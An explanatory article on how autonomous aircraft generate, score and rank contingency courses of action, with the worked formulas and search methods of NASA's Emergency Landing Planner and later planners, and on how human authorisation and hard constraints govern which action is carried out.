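# How an autonomous aircraft ranks courses of action by cost and benefit and acts on them under human authorisation

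## What does it mean for an aircraft to choose a course of action and act only when authorised?

An autonomous aircraft has onboard computers that can decide what to do next, within limits that people set. Much of the engineering deals with situations where something changes during a flight and the aircraft has to compare several possible responses and carry one out. Engineers call each complete response a course of action. Examples are continuing as planned and landing at a different airfield. In the design described here, the aircraft estimates the benefit and cost of each course of action, ranks them, and acts on the best one only if it has the authority to do so. Authority is a standing permission to carry out a given class of decision. A human grants it through authorisation, which can cover one action on the spot or a whole class of actions before take-off. The authoriser is the person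 entitled to approve or refuse, who may be a pilot on board, a remote pilot on the ground or a military commander.

### A cargo drone between two airports

*Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes a fictitious flight that makes a good running example. A UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, is the aircraft plus the ground equipment, links and people that control it. In the example, a cargo drone carries freight from regional airport A to airport B. Its route crosses a motorway and avoids no-fly zones around wind parks. If something goes wrong, it may land at a designated alternate, airport C.

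Suppose that two of the problems they consider happen at once. Rescue helicopters are responding to an accident on the motorway, so the drone cannot cross there, and a storm building on the way to B may be too strong for it to fly through safely. Each of these is a contingency, a failure or outside event that makes the current plan unsafe or impossible. Aircraft for this kind of route can weigh two tonnes or more, so a crash would do far more damage than one involving a parcel drone. Several companies, including Dronamics in Europe and Reliable Robotics in the United States, are trying to enter this market.

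The scenario covers planning but doesn't settle who approves what. UK regulations, as set out in the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), define a remote pilot as the person responsible for safely conducting the flight. That person either works the controls or, when the aircraft flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to change it. The final report of the same review, the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), recommends that on commercial flights the remote pilot should have the responsibilities of the commander of a crewed aircraft. The allocation below illustrates how approvals might be divided on that basis, though a different operating permit could change parts of it.

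| Course of action | Benefit and cost | Who may approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue on the planned route to B | Cargo arrives on time; risk to helicopters and to the drone | Nobody, while helicopters are over the road or the storm exceeds the drone's limits |
| Fly around both obstacles to B | Cargo arrives late; uses reserve fuel | Remote pilot, with permission for any new airspace |
| Circle and wait | Keeps B open; burns fuel while the storm grows | Remote pilot |
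| Divert to C | Drone and cargo safe; cargo in the wrong place | Remote pilot, or the operator in advance |
| Return to A | Drone safe and back at base; delivery fails | Remote pilot, or the operator in advance |
| End the flight away from any airport | Limits harm to people; probably loses the drone | Remote pilot, or the operator in advance for cases where no airport is in reach |

The operator, the company that runs the flights, can approve an action in advance by writing it into the drone's emergency procedures. The top row, unlike the others, describes a hard constraint, which removes an option from the list however well it scores otherwise, and no remote pilot can authorise an exception to it.

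### Automated and autonomous

Is this drone autonomous? British authorities have given at least three answers.

The Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, 2011) distinguishes automated from autonomous systems. An automated system responds to sensor inputs by following pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It can choose a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight, though a human may still oversee it. Its individual actions may be unpredictable even though its overall activity is predictable.

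The Ministry then set a very demanding standard for autonomy. An autonomous aircraft would have to reach the same understanding of its situation as a human, and would in effect be self-aware. No such technology existed, so the Ministry concluded that no unmanned aircraft then in service or in development was autonomous. An aircraft running very complex control rules would still be automated, even if its maker called it autonomous. By this test, the cargo drone is also automated, even if it ranks six options and picks the best.

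Four years earlier, in 2007, the engineers Charles Patchett of the defence company BAE Systems and Venkat Sastry of Cranfield University had set a much lower bar. Their conference paper, *Decision Architectures for Uninhabited Autonomous Air Systems*, calls a system autonomous if it is "capable of independent decision and action in pursuit of its objectives". The cargo drone easily meets this definition, which does not require understanding.

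Most critics of the Ministry's demanding definition were worried about weapons. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a British weapons-policy campaign group, objected that the phrase about higher-level intent made autonomous weapons technically infeasible for the foreseeable future. That is convenient for a ministry facing questions about them. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to Parliament said the standard might be unattainable and differed from the definitions many other states use. By then the phrase also appeared in the 2011 note's successor, the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017), which the Ministry has since withdrawn as well.

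The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) gives the current military definition of an autonomous system as one "capable of acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators". The Ministry kept the earlier definition's sentence about deciding on a course of action from several alternatives, but dropped the requirement for understanding. It also added that machine learning may let such a system change its own actions without human intervention. Automated systems, by contrast, perform only pre-programmed actions. The Ministry also quotes a NATO definition, in which autonomy involves "independently composing and selecting among different courses of action". Both definitions include a drone that works out a new route around a storm and exclude one that only triggers a stored route home.

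The test in civil law is instead whether a remote pilot can intervene. If one can, the flight is remotely piloted, however much the machine does by itself. The Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* adds that an automatic return home after the loss of the control link does not make a flight autonomous, because it is a pre-programmed emergency procedure. The Law Commission considered creating a new legal role of "flight supervisor" for someone who watches over several aircraft and steps in only by exception, but decided against it because such a person can still intervene and so is a remote pilot. A flight is autonomous in law only when nobody can intervene, and responsibility then shifts towards the operator.

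So an engineer would describe a drone that ranks its options and waits for a remote pilot's approval as autonomous. A lawyer, who needs to know whom to hold responsible, would call it remotely piloted. Both descriptions are right for their purposes, but the engineering sense is more useful for explaining how an aircraft chooses. From here on, "autonomous" describes a system that can itself decide and act in pursuit of its objectives.

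### Where the idea came from

Patchett and Sastry did their work under ASTRAEA, a joint research programme of the UK government, industry and universities. It aimed to let uninhabited aircraft fly routinely in ordinary civil airspace instead of in areas reserved for them. Patchett, a former Royal Air Force navigator, led the autonomous systems research group at BAE Systems and later developed the work into a doctoral thesis at Cranfield. The thesis, *On the derivation and analysis of decision architectures for unmanned aircraft systems* (Patchett, 2013), proposed moving authority from the ground controller to an onboard system that could understand its situation and "make appropriate decisions when authorised".

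At the time, the expected way to make unmanned aircraft safe was tight human control from the ground, but Patchett saw three obstacles to this.

Cost was one reason to let the aircraft choose its own course of action. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft saves little if a pilot on the ground has to replace them, and the Ministry of Defence reported in 2011 that unmanned systems could have as large a manpower bill as crewed ones, or a larger one. It saves more if one person can look after many aircraft, as Nagarajan and colleagues expect with cargo drones, but that person cannot fly each of them by hand.

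The radio connection between an uncrewed aircraft and its remote pilot is also unreliable. When the aircraft loses it, a condition called lost link, human control stops whether or not anyone planned for it.

Patchett's remaining concern was the pilot's remoteness, which he identified as a major contributor in an analysis of crewed and unmanned accidents. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly say that the person on the ground today may lack an accurate, up-to-date picture of the aircraft's surroundings or be too busy to work through the alternatives in time.

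Patchett went further and argued that unmanned aircraft could approach the safety of conventional crewed ones with technology already available, if engineers substantially redesigned how unmanned aircraft make decisions. His forecast relied on an accident model he called preliminary, so it is better read as an argument for building the system than as a measurement of its safety.

One of the main reasons to give an aircraft authority is so that it can act when it loses its link to human operators. Nobody can authorise an action while the link is down, so a rule that requires live approval would remove this benefit. The aircraft therefore needs either permission granted before the link fails or a fallback that requires no permission.

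The early trials were simulated. In December 2006 the BAE Systems team flew a virtual aircraft through a routine search and rescue mission at its laboratory in Warton, northern England. In the next, more demanding test, the aircraft was to set off from Aberporth in Wales for Sumburgh in the far north of Scotland and, on the way, receive an order to search for survivors of an imaginary yacht race disaster. It would need to re-plan its route and fuel, avoid weather and other traffic, and decide whether to divert to another landing site, all with minimum help from the human controller. The team also planned to give aircrew the same emergencies in a cockpit simulator and compare their responses with the aircraft's.

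### From information to action

The decision process that Patchett and Sastry proposed can be followed through with the cargo drone.

1. The aircraft gathers information. Its sensors and radio links supply the weather, the position of other traffic, the fuel state and the health of its own systems.
2. It builds an understanding of the situation, in three stages: perceiving (there is a storm cell ahead), comprehending (the cell lies across the route to B) and projecting (it will still be there when the drone arrives).
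3. It generates plans, such as a route around the storm or a diversion to C.
4. It scores each plan, using the value of the possible outcomes and how probable they are.
5. It selects the plan with the best score.
6. It checks whether it has the authority to put that plan into effect.
7. It acts, by changing course, and the new position and conditions feed the next round.

Search and scoring methods vary a lot between designs, but the order of the steps is fairly stable. Patchett and Sastry assembled that order from three existing theories. Classical decision theory supplied the scoring, but it assumes that a list of acceptable alternatives already exists. The other two were the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of expert judgement and the American military strategist John Boyd's observe, orient, decide, act cycle. Both start earlier, with assessing the situation.

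Patchett and Sastry made the authority check a requirement on the whole system. The aircraft must be able to determine whether it may act on a decision, and the human operator controls that permission. They likened the check to a "meta-control", a control over the controls. Levels of authority determine how finely an operator can divide up these permissions.

Not every action passes through all seven steps. Patchett and Sastry listed ten mechanisms that could control the aircraft. The simplest is a direct reaction from sensor to control surface, with no deliberation. In four of the ten, a human decides, stepping in at a different stage of the process in each. The operator can take over the controls, make the decision from information the aircraft has processed, choose among plans the aircraft has scored, or order a plan of their own. Authorising the aircraft's top choice is only one of the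 ways a person can take part.

### Why selecting is not yet deciding

Patchett and Sastry separated choosing a course of action, such as diverting, from deciding on it (steps 5 and 6), though most people would see these as one step. They used a definition from decision analysis, in which a decision is a commitment to allocate resources irrevocably. They also cited a lexicon of the field that compares a decision to writing a cheque and delivering it to the payee. A new decision may reverse the old one, but it can't undo the delivery of the first cheque.

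For the drone, the resource is mostly fuel. Giving the diversion to C the top score commits no fuel, and the scores can change a minute later. Turning towards C burns fuel that the drone cannot recover, and once it has burned enough, it can no longer reach B. The commitment therefore happens at the turn, and the top-scoring option is only a recommendation until someone or something with authority commits the aircraft to it. If the remote pilot has to approve the diversion, the drone prepares the decision but the remote pilot makes it, in this strict sense. If the operator approved such diversions before take-off, the drone makes the decision itself.

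Patchett and Sastry conceded that not everyone accepts this definition, particularly researchers who work on intelligent software agents. They also departed from it themselves when summarising classical decision theory, where they called the choice of the best option "the decision" and the carrying out of it "the action", which puts the decision back at step 5. Still, the strict definition makes it clear where the authority check belongs. It also implies that waiting for approval commits resources, because the drone is still flying and burning fuel.

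### Expected utility and recognition

The scoring in step 4 rests on expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. For a course of action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where p is the probability of the outcome if the aircraft takes that action, and U is its value.

Suppose the helicopters have left and the storm is for now within the drone's limits, so continuing to B is an option again. Using invented figures, let an on-time delivery be worth 100 and damage to the drone from a worsening storm be worth −150. If the chance of a clean flight is 0.8, continuing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−150) = 50. Diverting to C gets the cargo down safely but in the wrong place, which is worth 60 and is close to certain. Diverting therefore ranks above continuing, even though the most likely result of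 continuing is an on-time delivery, which is worth more than a safe landing at C.

The margin is thin. B comes out ahead if the chance of a clean flight is above 0.84, or if the odds stay the same but someone values the damaged drone at −80 instead of −150, since continuing then scores 64. The scores are easy to calculate, but the probabilities and values behind them are hard to set.

Experienced people often decide without listing or scoring alternatives. In Klein's theory of recognition-primed decision making, an expert recognises a situation as a familiar type and takes the response that goes with it. For example, a pilot who has met many storms may turn for the alternate airport as soon as the one ahead looks like the bad ones. This method depends on understanding the situation well enough to recognise it correctly.

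Patchett and Sastry thought an aircraft could do this too. In the crude version, it follows a rule. Their example was that an aircraft under attack should turn by 180 degrees. In a more sophisticated version, it searches a database of past cases for the closest match and retrieves the response used then. This approach is quick, and easy to check beforehand if there are few rules, but it can fail when circumstances combine in an unfamiliar way. A rule for storms might send the drone back towards A, across a motorway where helicopters have since arrived, unless somebody had written a rule for storms and helicopters together. Patchett and Sastry also allowed the aircraft to combine the two approaches, using recognition to shortlist suitable plans and expected utility to choose among them.

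According to Nagarajan and colleagues, drones today typically follow pre-defined procedures for foreseeable problems such as a lost link, low fuel or another aircraft on a collision course. These procedures do not reconsider the mission's goals, and do not necessarily weigh the mission against the aircraft's survival. The remote operator usually still makes any changes of plan. Wu and colleagues showed in 2009 that an onboard computer could plan a route against several criteria at once, though only to a single destination. Nagarajan and colleagues found few designs that combine such planning with emergency handling, and none they reviewed lets the aircraft itself consider giving up one goal to save another. They intend to build one that does and test it in flight.

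## How does the aircraft find its options and rank them in time?

The cargo drone had three airports to choose from. An airliner at high altitude may have hundreds within reach, and several routes around the weather to each. Before anyone can approve a diversion, a computer has to reduce these options to a short ranked list. It has only seconds, because the aircraft keeps moving and some options are soon out of reach.

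NASA's Emergency Landing Planner is a good example because its developers published both the formulas behind the ranking and the time it took. The work goes back to 1989, when the rear engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and the debris cut the hydraulic lines, leaving the crew with no working control surfaces. A flight instructor on board steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 185 of the 296 people aboard survived the landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Accidents like this led engineers to develop adaptive controllers, which let a pilot fly a damaged aircraft with the normal controls. The pilot still has to choose where to land, and Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues addressed that problem in their 2009 paper, *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*.

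Their software carried out steps 3 and 4 of the decision process, generating and scoring plans. It proposed landing sites and routes to the pilot, who chose among them and committed to the choice.

### Inputs and obstacles

The planner starts from the aircraft's position, speed, direction and altitude. It also uses the control envelope, which is the range of speeds, bank angles and descent rates at which the damaged aircraft can still fly, along with the landing sites within range, their runways, weather and emergency services, and the obstacles on the way to them.

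Only terrain counts as a hard obstacle, which no route may cross. Built-up areas, restricted airspace, thunderstorms, icing and turbulence are soft obstacles, which a route may cross but which worsen its score. These rules are more permissive than those for the cargo drone, which could not cross the motorway while the helicopters were there. For an airliner with a failing wing, a short cut through restricted airspace may be the best option.

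The planner stores each obstacle as a column, with an outline on the map, a floor, a ceiling and a level of risk. Terrain and airspace boundaries change slowly, so the planner can prepare those columns once a day, but it has to build the weather columns during the flight.

The control envelope is the weakest of these inputs. Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues wrote in *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (2011) that their biggest assumption was that the damaged aircraft's envelope is completely known. Engineers can work out and store the envelope in advance for a dead engine or a jammed control surface, but not for arbitrary damage. The envelope may also keep changing. If the left wing is damaged and leaking fuel, the aircraft at first tends to roll left because that wing has lost lift. As the fuel drains, the wing gets lighter, and eventually the aircraft tends to roll right. Whether a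 crosswind from the left or from the right is safer then depends on how long the flight to the runway takes. The team knew of no published method for planning a route under such conditions.

### Drawing a map of possible routes

There are infinitely many paths from an aircraft to a runway, so a planner has to work with a finite map of path segments. The NASA team tried several kinds of map before finding one that was fast enough.

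The team first divided the airspace into blocks one square mile in area and 1,000 feet high. That made two to three million blocks, too many to search in time when there was a lot of bad weather or high ground. The grid also produced zigzag routes, because a path could leave a block only at certain angles. Every turn adds risk for a damaged aircraft, so the planner penalised routes for turns that no pilot would have made. The team then tried a probabilistic roadmap, which connects points scattered at random through the airspace. Those routes wandered, and the search time varied widely.

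The 2009 version builds its map from the obstacles. Seen from above, the shortest way around a set of polygons runs in straight lines from corner to corner, so the planner draws lines between the aircraft, the corners of the obstacles and the landing site. It discards many of the lines that cannot belong to a shortest path, then adds others that pass above, below or through an obstacle. In one small example, the first step cut the map from 58 lines to 45, and the second increased it to 69.

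Altitude varies continuously, so the planner treats it separately, as a range. For example, an aircraft at 20,000 feet that can lose between 100 and 500 feet per mile could be anywhere from 15,000 to 19,000 feet after ten miles. The planner carries that whole range forward and removes any altitudes that terrain or weather blocks.

By 2011 the team had gone back to the probabilistic roadmap, probably because of a weakness in the corner-to-corner map that they had already named in 2009. That map mostly leaves out how an aircraft moves and instead enlarges each obstacle to leave room for turns. This usually works, but an aircraft that can turn in only one direction may need a long loop to line up with a runway, and the probabilistic roadmap's random points make such loops easier to find.

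### Searching the map with A*

The 2011 planner places 1,000 points, including the aircraft's position and an approach point for every runway in range. It joins each point to its 100 nearest neighbours, making 100,000 segments, or edges. It then searches for good routes with A*, a standard method for finding the best path through a network without examining all of it.

For each partly built path, A* combines how good the path has been so far with an estimate of how good the rest could be. It always extends the path with the best combined score. As long as the estimate never understates how good the rest could be, the first complete path to have the best combined score is the best one in the network.

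In *Demonstration of the Emergency Landing Planner*, Kurklu, Meuleau and colleagues explain how the planner calculates the two parts. For the stretch already covered, it multiplies the chances of getting through each segment safely. For the remainder, it multiplies the chance of safely flying a straight line to the runway in clear weather by the chance of a safe approach and landing there. No real route can be safer than a straight line through clear air, so this estimate is never lower than the actual chance of success.

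Suppose a path that skirts a storm has a combined score of 0.70, while another cuts through the storm and has only a 0.35 chance of getting that far. Even if the rest of the second path were perfect, its score could not exceed 0.35, so A* saves time by not exploring it further unless the first path turns out much worse than estimated. In the team's scenarios, A* examined only about 20 percent of the edges, and the planner produced its ranked list in under 6 seconds. The demonstration of the same year used a denser map, with 2,000 points and 400,000 edges, and took under 10 seconds, the target the team had set in 2009. At that speed, the planner can run again whenever the weather, the aircraft's position or the damage changes.

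Even the best path in a random network can be a poor route for the aircraft. Routes from the 2011 maps were often far from the best possible and looked odd on the cockpit display. Adding many more points would have fixed this but slowed the search. Instead, the planner builds a second, dense network from the points along the route it has found, then runs A* again to straighten the route.

### Putting a number on the risk

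The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. In 2009, Meuleau and colleagues set out formulas that measured risk as the expected loss of life, which let them count people on the ground together with those on board.

For one leg of the flight, the chance of keeping control is

P(leg) = (p × w^s)^D

where p is the chance of keeping control over one nautical mile, D is the length of the leg in nautical miles, w is the chance that an undamaged aircraft gets through a mile of light bad weather, and s is the severity of the weather, from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme). In clear weather the w term drops out. The team set w at 0.9, so a healthy airliner in an extreme thunderstorm has a chance of 0.9^5, or about 0.59, of surviving each mile with control intact. They conceded that this might be too low. Taken literally it surely is, as it would also mean that light turbulence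 causes one aircraft in ten to lose control every mile. Its purpose is to push routes away from weather.

The team added a further factor of 0.99 per mile for the possibility that the damage gets worse. Turns carry their own risk, so with t as the chance of getting through one turn and n as the number of turns,

P(route) = t^n × P(leg 1) × P(leg 2) × …

With B people on board, the expected number of deaths on the way is B × (1 − P(route)).

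Near the airport, cloud and visibility matter more. Pilots on an instrument approach descend to a decision altitude, typically 200 feet, where they must see the runway or abandon the landing. The planner sets the cloud factor at 0 if the cloud base is below the decision altitude and at 1 if it is at least 1,000 feet above it. In between, the factor rises linearly, so a cloud base of 700 feet gives 0.5. The visibility factor rises the same way from 0 at half a mile to 1 at three miles, so visibility of one mile gives 0.2.

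The approach is also where a crash could kill people on the ground. The team assumed that an airliner coming down in a populated area kills everyone within a tenth of a square mile. With N people per square mile below, the expected loss is

(0.1 × N + B) × (1 − P(cloud) × P(visibility) × P(leg))

Over a suburb with 5,000 people per square mile, that puts 500 people on the ground at risk as well as, say, 150 on board. If the chance of a crash on approach is 1 percent, the expected loss is 6.5 lives, compared with 1.5 over empty country. At 20 percent, the expected loss is 130 lives, compared with 30. The same flight path can therefore be acceptable for an aircraft with one dead engine in good weather, while an aircraft that is barely controllable has a strong reason to go elsewhere.

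For the landing, the team used a rule of thumb that an aircraft needs 40 feet of runway for each knot of speed at touchdown, after subtracting any headwind. Water, snow or ice can double that. If the runway is too short, the chance of a safe landing is the length available divided by the length needed. Similar factors cover runway width, touchdown speed and crosswind, and the planner multiplies them all into P(runway). Emergency services then enter through an exponent:

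expected deaths on landing = B × (1 − P(runway)^(2 − f))

where f runs from 0 for no services to 1 for good ones. With 150 people aboard and a 0.9 chance of a safe landing, good services give 15 expected deaths and no services give about 28.

These figures are less exact than they look. Landing on a runway that is 10 percent too short does not kill a tenth of the passengers on average, because an aircraft that rolls off the end slowly may hurt nobody. The team knew this and wanted only a "rough means of ranking alternatives". They planned to show pilots an ordered list with symbols for the main risks of each option, without the numbers. After airline crews had tried the planner in a simulator, Meuleau and colleagues also listed risks that were missing from the formulas or given too little weight: crosswinds when the rudder is damaged, tyres that burst in a fast landing, and rough ground near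 the approach.

A rough ordering can still be sensible. In a test over Arizona in the 2009 paper, the planner ranked runway 03 at Flagstaff first, using a route around a line of thunderstorms. Runway 21, the same strip approached from the other end, offered a shorter flight and a better wind, but the route to it went through the storms. When the team reduced the aircraft's range, it could no longer make the detour, and the runways at Winslow ranked first. They also ranked first when the team made the aircraft harder to control, because the routes there were more direct and had fewer turns.

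### Two airports and one guess

The ranking can also depend on a number that nobody knows. For example, an aircraft carrying 150 people in clear weather has an approach speed of 180 knots and no headwind, so it needs 40 × 180 = 7,200 feet of runway. Airport N is 20 nautical miles away, but its runway is only 6,000 feet long. Airport F is 60 nautical miles away and has all the runway the aircraft could need. Both have good emergency services.

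If we ignore turns and people on the ground, and assume that only runway length affects the landing, the chance of surviving is the chance of reaching the runway times the chance of landing safely. The 2009 paper has no rule for combining the phases of a flight, but multiplying them matches how the 2011 search scores a path. The chance of landing safely is 6,000 / 7,200, or 0.83, at N and 1 at F.

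| | Airport N | Airport F |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 20 miles | 60 miles |
| Chance of a safe landing on arrival | 0.83 | 1 |
| Chance of getting there, at 0.99 per mile | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Expected deaths, at 0.99 per mile | 48 | 68 |
| Chance of getting there, at 0.999 per mile | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Expected deaths, at 0.999 per mile | 27 | 9 |

Airport N is clearly better if the crew's probability of keeping control is 0.99 per mile, but airport F is better by a factor of three if it is 0.999. The ranking reverses at about 0.9955, where each airport has roughly 36 expected deaths.

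Nobody can measure that probability to three decimal places for an aircraft damaged a few minutes ago. The NASA team assumed a value of 0.99 to account for the risk of further deterioration, not including any difficulty in controlling the aircraft in its current state. They expected this value to create only a mild preference for closer airports, but here the extra 40 miles to F cut the chance of arriving by a third.

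Some rankings hold over a much wider range of values. With a 30-knot headwind at N, the aircraft would need only 6,000 feet of runway, and N would rank first at any value below 1. A planner could test how well a ranking holds by repeating the calculation over a range of plausible values and marking the choices where the top option changes. The person approving the diversion would then know whether the top ranking depends on the weather report or on a guessed value.

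### Rules and weights from experts

The judgements can also come from pilots. In *A Fuzzy-based Site Selection Framework for Emergency Landings of Commercial Aircraft* (2022), Rahman, Zammit and Gauci wrote 1,495 rules for airliners that have lost all thrust, after discussions with airline pilots. One rule rates the risk of a descent as medium if the clearance above terrain is medium and the distance from thunderstorms is high.

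The logic is "fuzzy" because the categories overlap. A runway of 1,950 metres counts as partly average and partly long, so a difference of a few metres does not change the score abruptly. Rules can also let one factor offset another, such as a long runway making up for a slippery surface. The system scores the descent, the approach, the landing and some general factors separately, then combines the four scores into an overall risk between 0 and 1.

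In the first test, an Airbus A320 lost both engines at 35,000 feet with four runways in gliding range. The system rated the runways' overall risks at 0.60, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.69. An airline captain with more than 20 years of experience, who had not seen these results, agreed on the best two and swapped the other two. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one captain and one invented emergency, and the two runways he swapped had nearly the same score. His comments on the reasoning are more informative than the match, because a system that gets the order right for reasons a pilot would reject may go wrong in the next case. He would have given weather more weight than terrain, because weather moves. He also thought instrument landing aids deserved less weight than the rules gave them, because an aircraft without engines probably can't follow the standard glide path.

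*Embedding Human Expert Cognition and Real-Time Trajectory Planning in Autonomous UAS* (Narayan, 2011) describes software that recorded which flight paths an expert chose in simulated missions. It worked out from those choices how much weight the expert placed on each criterion, so Narayan did not need to ask experts for rules. The aircraft then used the weights to rank its own paths. A scheduling program adjusted how finely the search divided up the possible manoeuvres, so that it would produce a flyable path, if one existed, before time ran out. Narayan tested the system only in simulation, with a fixed-wing aircraft flying low among obstacles.

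An aircraft can also choose a course of action without ranking every option. *Computational Architecture for Autonomous Decision-Making in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sankararaman and Goebel, 2018) proposes sorting a drone's flight paths into four classes by the probability of trouble such as a flat battery or a collision. A path can be safe, unusual but still safe, unsafe enough that the drone should abort and land, or so unsafe that it should ditch where it will do no damage. Thresholds are easier to explain than a long list of scores, but someone has to set them, and they do not help the drone choose between two paths in the same class.

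All of these methods still involve guesswork in the two-airport example, but they move it into the rules, weights or thresholds, where experts may find it easier to judge.

### Seconds, averages and stragglers

Computers have become much faster since 2011, but researchers have used the extra speed to weigh more factors, so time is still short. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) studies a Cessna 182, a small propeller aircraft, that loses its engine near Washington, D.C. The aircraft has to glide to one of six airfields while avoiding airline traffic, helicopter routes and no-fly zones, and preferably populated areas.

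Their planner ranks the airfields by a weighted score before it looks for a route. The largest weight, 0.5, goes to how much height the aircraft has to spare on a direct line to the field. Staying away from commercial traffic and staying away from military bases each have a weight of 0.15, a headwind has 0.1 and runway size has 0.05. The weights add up to 0.95, which doesn't affect the order. The planner then searches for a path to the top-ranked field and tries the next one only if that search fails. This is quicker than scoring routes and runways together, as NASA's planner did. The drawback is that if the search finds any path to the top-ranked field, the planner never considers a slightly lower-ranked field with a much safer route.

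Tekaslan and Atkins also gave up the guarantee that A* offers. With an estimate that was never too pessimistic, their search found the best routes but took minutes. They switched to estimates that can be too pessimistic, which steer the search to a decent route sooner, on the grounds that in an emergency "solution availability outweighs solution optimality". These are the times they measured on a laptop, over 1,000 simulated emergencies for each kind of risk:

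| Risk the planner minimises | Airfields tried | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to air traffic | Top-ranked only | 2.9 s | 28 s |
| Air traffic and people on the ground | Top-ranked only | 9 s | 55 s |
| Exposure to air traffic | Others if the search fails | 16 s | 264 s |
| Air traffic and people on the ground | Others if the search fails | 30 s | 366 s |

The average times in the top half of the table would be short enough for most emergencies, but the longest times would be too long because a gliding aircraft continuously loses height. Tekaslan and Atkins set a limit of three seconds, roughly the time it takes to steady a Cessna after an engine failure.

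They therefore kept a simple method in reserve. A Dubins path joins two positions and headings using only straight lines and turns of a fixed radius. A computer can usually find one in well under a second, so the aircraft has an acceptable plan almost at once, and often a better one from the search a little later. In the runs that considered only air traffic, the search failed in 18 emergencies and the Dubins method in seven, never in the same one. Where both produced a route, the search's route had clearly less exposure to traffic in 621 cases, clearly more in 95, and about the same in 259. The search had a 62 percent chance of finishing within three seconds and beating the Dubins path, or 36 percent in runs that also considered people on the ground.

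The slower calculations are still useful before take-off. Tekaslan and Atkins suggest that the flight computer could work out and store emergency landings for many points along the planned route. If an engine failed, the computer would only have to look up the nearest match. This is a more elaborate form of the recognition method and shares its weakness in unfamiliar situations. Traffic and weather may have changed since take-off, and the aircraft may have damage that no stored plan allows for.

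Running the planner on a powerful computer on the ground would also save time. Sankararaman and Goebel compared several ways of dividing the work between aircraft and ground. Remote computing makes the onboard equipment lighter and easier to upgrade, but the decision depends on the radio link. The aircraft would still need at least a simple planner on board in case that link is lost.

Later in 2026, the same group dropped the assumption that other traffic follows fixed patterns. The planner in *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) takes account of where each nearby aircraft intends to fly. If the emergency route still conflicts with another aircraft, the system keeps the route and works out a change for the other aircraft. It can hold that aircraft on the ground, change its speed or altitude, lengthen its path or, as the most disruptive measure, divert it to a holding point.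 Each change must be within that aircraft's limits and not increase the risk between it and the remaining traffic.

The group simulated more than 900 forced landings in recorded Washington traffic. The system found a workable change for all 575 conflicts, and the slowest case took 5.7 seconds, including one second for the radio exchange. In 93.5 percent of cases the advice met the 35-second threshold in the American standard for detect-and-avoid systems. These results assume that other aircraft share their plans and follow the advice, which many light aircraft are not equipped to do. If the aircraft only has to find somewhere to land, planning the landing route and rearranging the traffic around it takes about six seconds in total.

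### Routes are easier than goals

All of the emergency planners above assume that the flight has to end soon, and rank only the ways of ending it. They do not consider the most important choice, which is whether to end the flight soon or keep going, for example by continuing as planned or by making two more deliveries and then landing.

Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish tactical responses, such as flying around a storm or gliding to a field after an engine failure, from strategic ones, which change the goals of the mission. They found plenty of research on tactical responses, including route planning that allows for shifting winds, fuel and the number of people on the ground at different times of day. They consider emergency landing so well researched that they intend to build on existing methods.

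The gap is in strategic choices by a single aircraft. Studies of task assignment mostly deal with which drone in a fleet should do which job. Planners for a single drone usually treat every task as essential and look for the best route connecting them all. The survey covers representative papers and is not a systematic review, so it may have missed some exceptions. But Narayan's thesis and the work from Atkins's group also fit the pattern, because they optimise the path to a goal that somebody has already set.

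Suppose a drone carrying relief supplies to five villages finds people standing in the first drop zone. It could wait, move on and come back later, or give up on that village. If a headwind is using up its fuel, it may have to skip a village. There are 326 possible plans for five drops, counting every choice of which villages to serve and in what order, and each plan needs its own routes and landing sites. A computer can easily list these plans, but ranking them is difficult.

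Nagarajan and colleagues say that if two plans achieve all the goals and one keeps an additional landing site within reach, that one should rank higher. This choice is easy because the better plan gives up nothing. It is much harder to compare a plan that serves all five villages but leaves no alternate landing site with one that serves three and leaves two. That comparison needs a measure of what a delivery is worth against the risk of losing the aircraft, and they list defining such measures as future work.

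## Why are cost and benefit hard to define?

Even with better sensors and faster computers, someone would have to decide what goes into the score, how the items compare, and whose opinion is final before the relief drone could rank a plan for five villages against a plan for three.

### What counts

In an airliner emergency, the people on board usually matter most. NASA's planner counted only lives, not the price of the aircraft. A cargo drone carries nobody, so its designers can treat a crash in an empty field as a loss of property.

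Removing the crew from an aircraft can also change which flights seem worth making. The Ministry of Defence worried in 2011 that commanders with no aircrew to lose might use force sooner. It also accepted that sparing aircrew is a moral gain in itself.

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, listed four things for an uncrewed civil aircraft to avoid: harming people, harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. They offered these only as examples, and added more as soon as they worked through particular emergencies, including collisions with crewed aircraft, damage to critical infrastructure, and breaches of the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules that pilots follow.

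Some legal rules are difficult to treat as hard constraints because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, people expect a human pilot to break the Rules of the Air when that would save a life. In one of their scenarios, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps matching the manoeuvre. A left turn would break the rules but be much better than a collision. The ban on crossing the motorway under the rescue helicopters can be absolute because the cargo drone can turn back, but a rule is harder to treat as absolute if obeying it might leave the aircraft with no safe option.

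Categories of cost also overlap. Hitting a power line damages property, and it also endangers patients if the line supplies a hospital. A designer who includes both costs may count the same harm twice, but including only the property damage leaves out the danger to patients.

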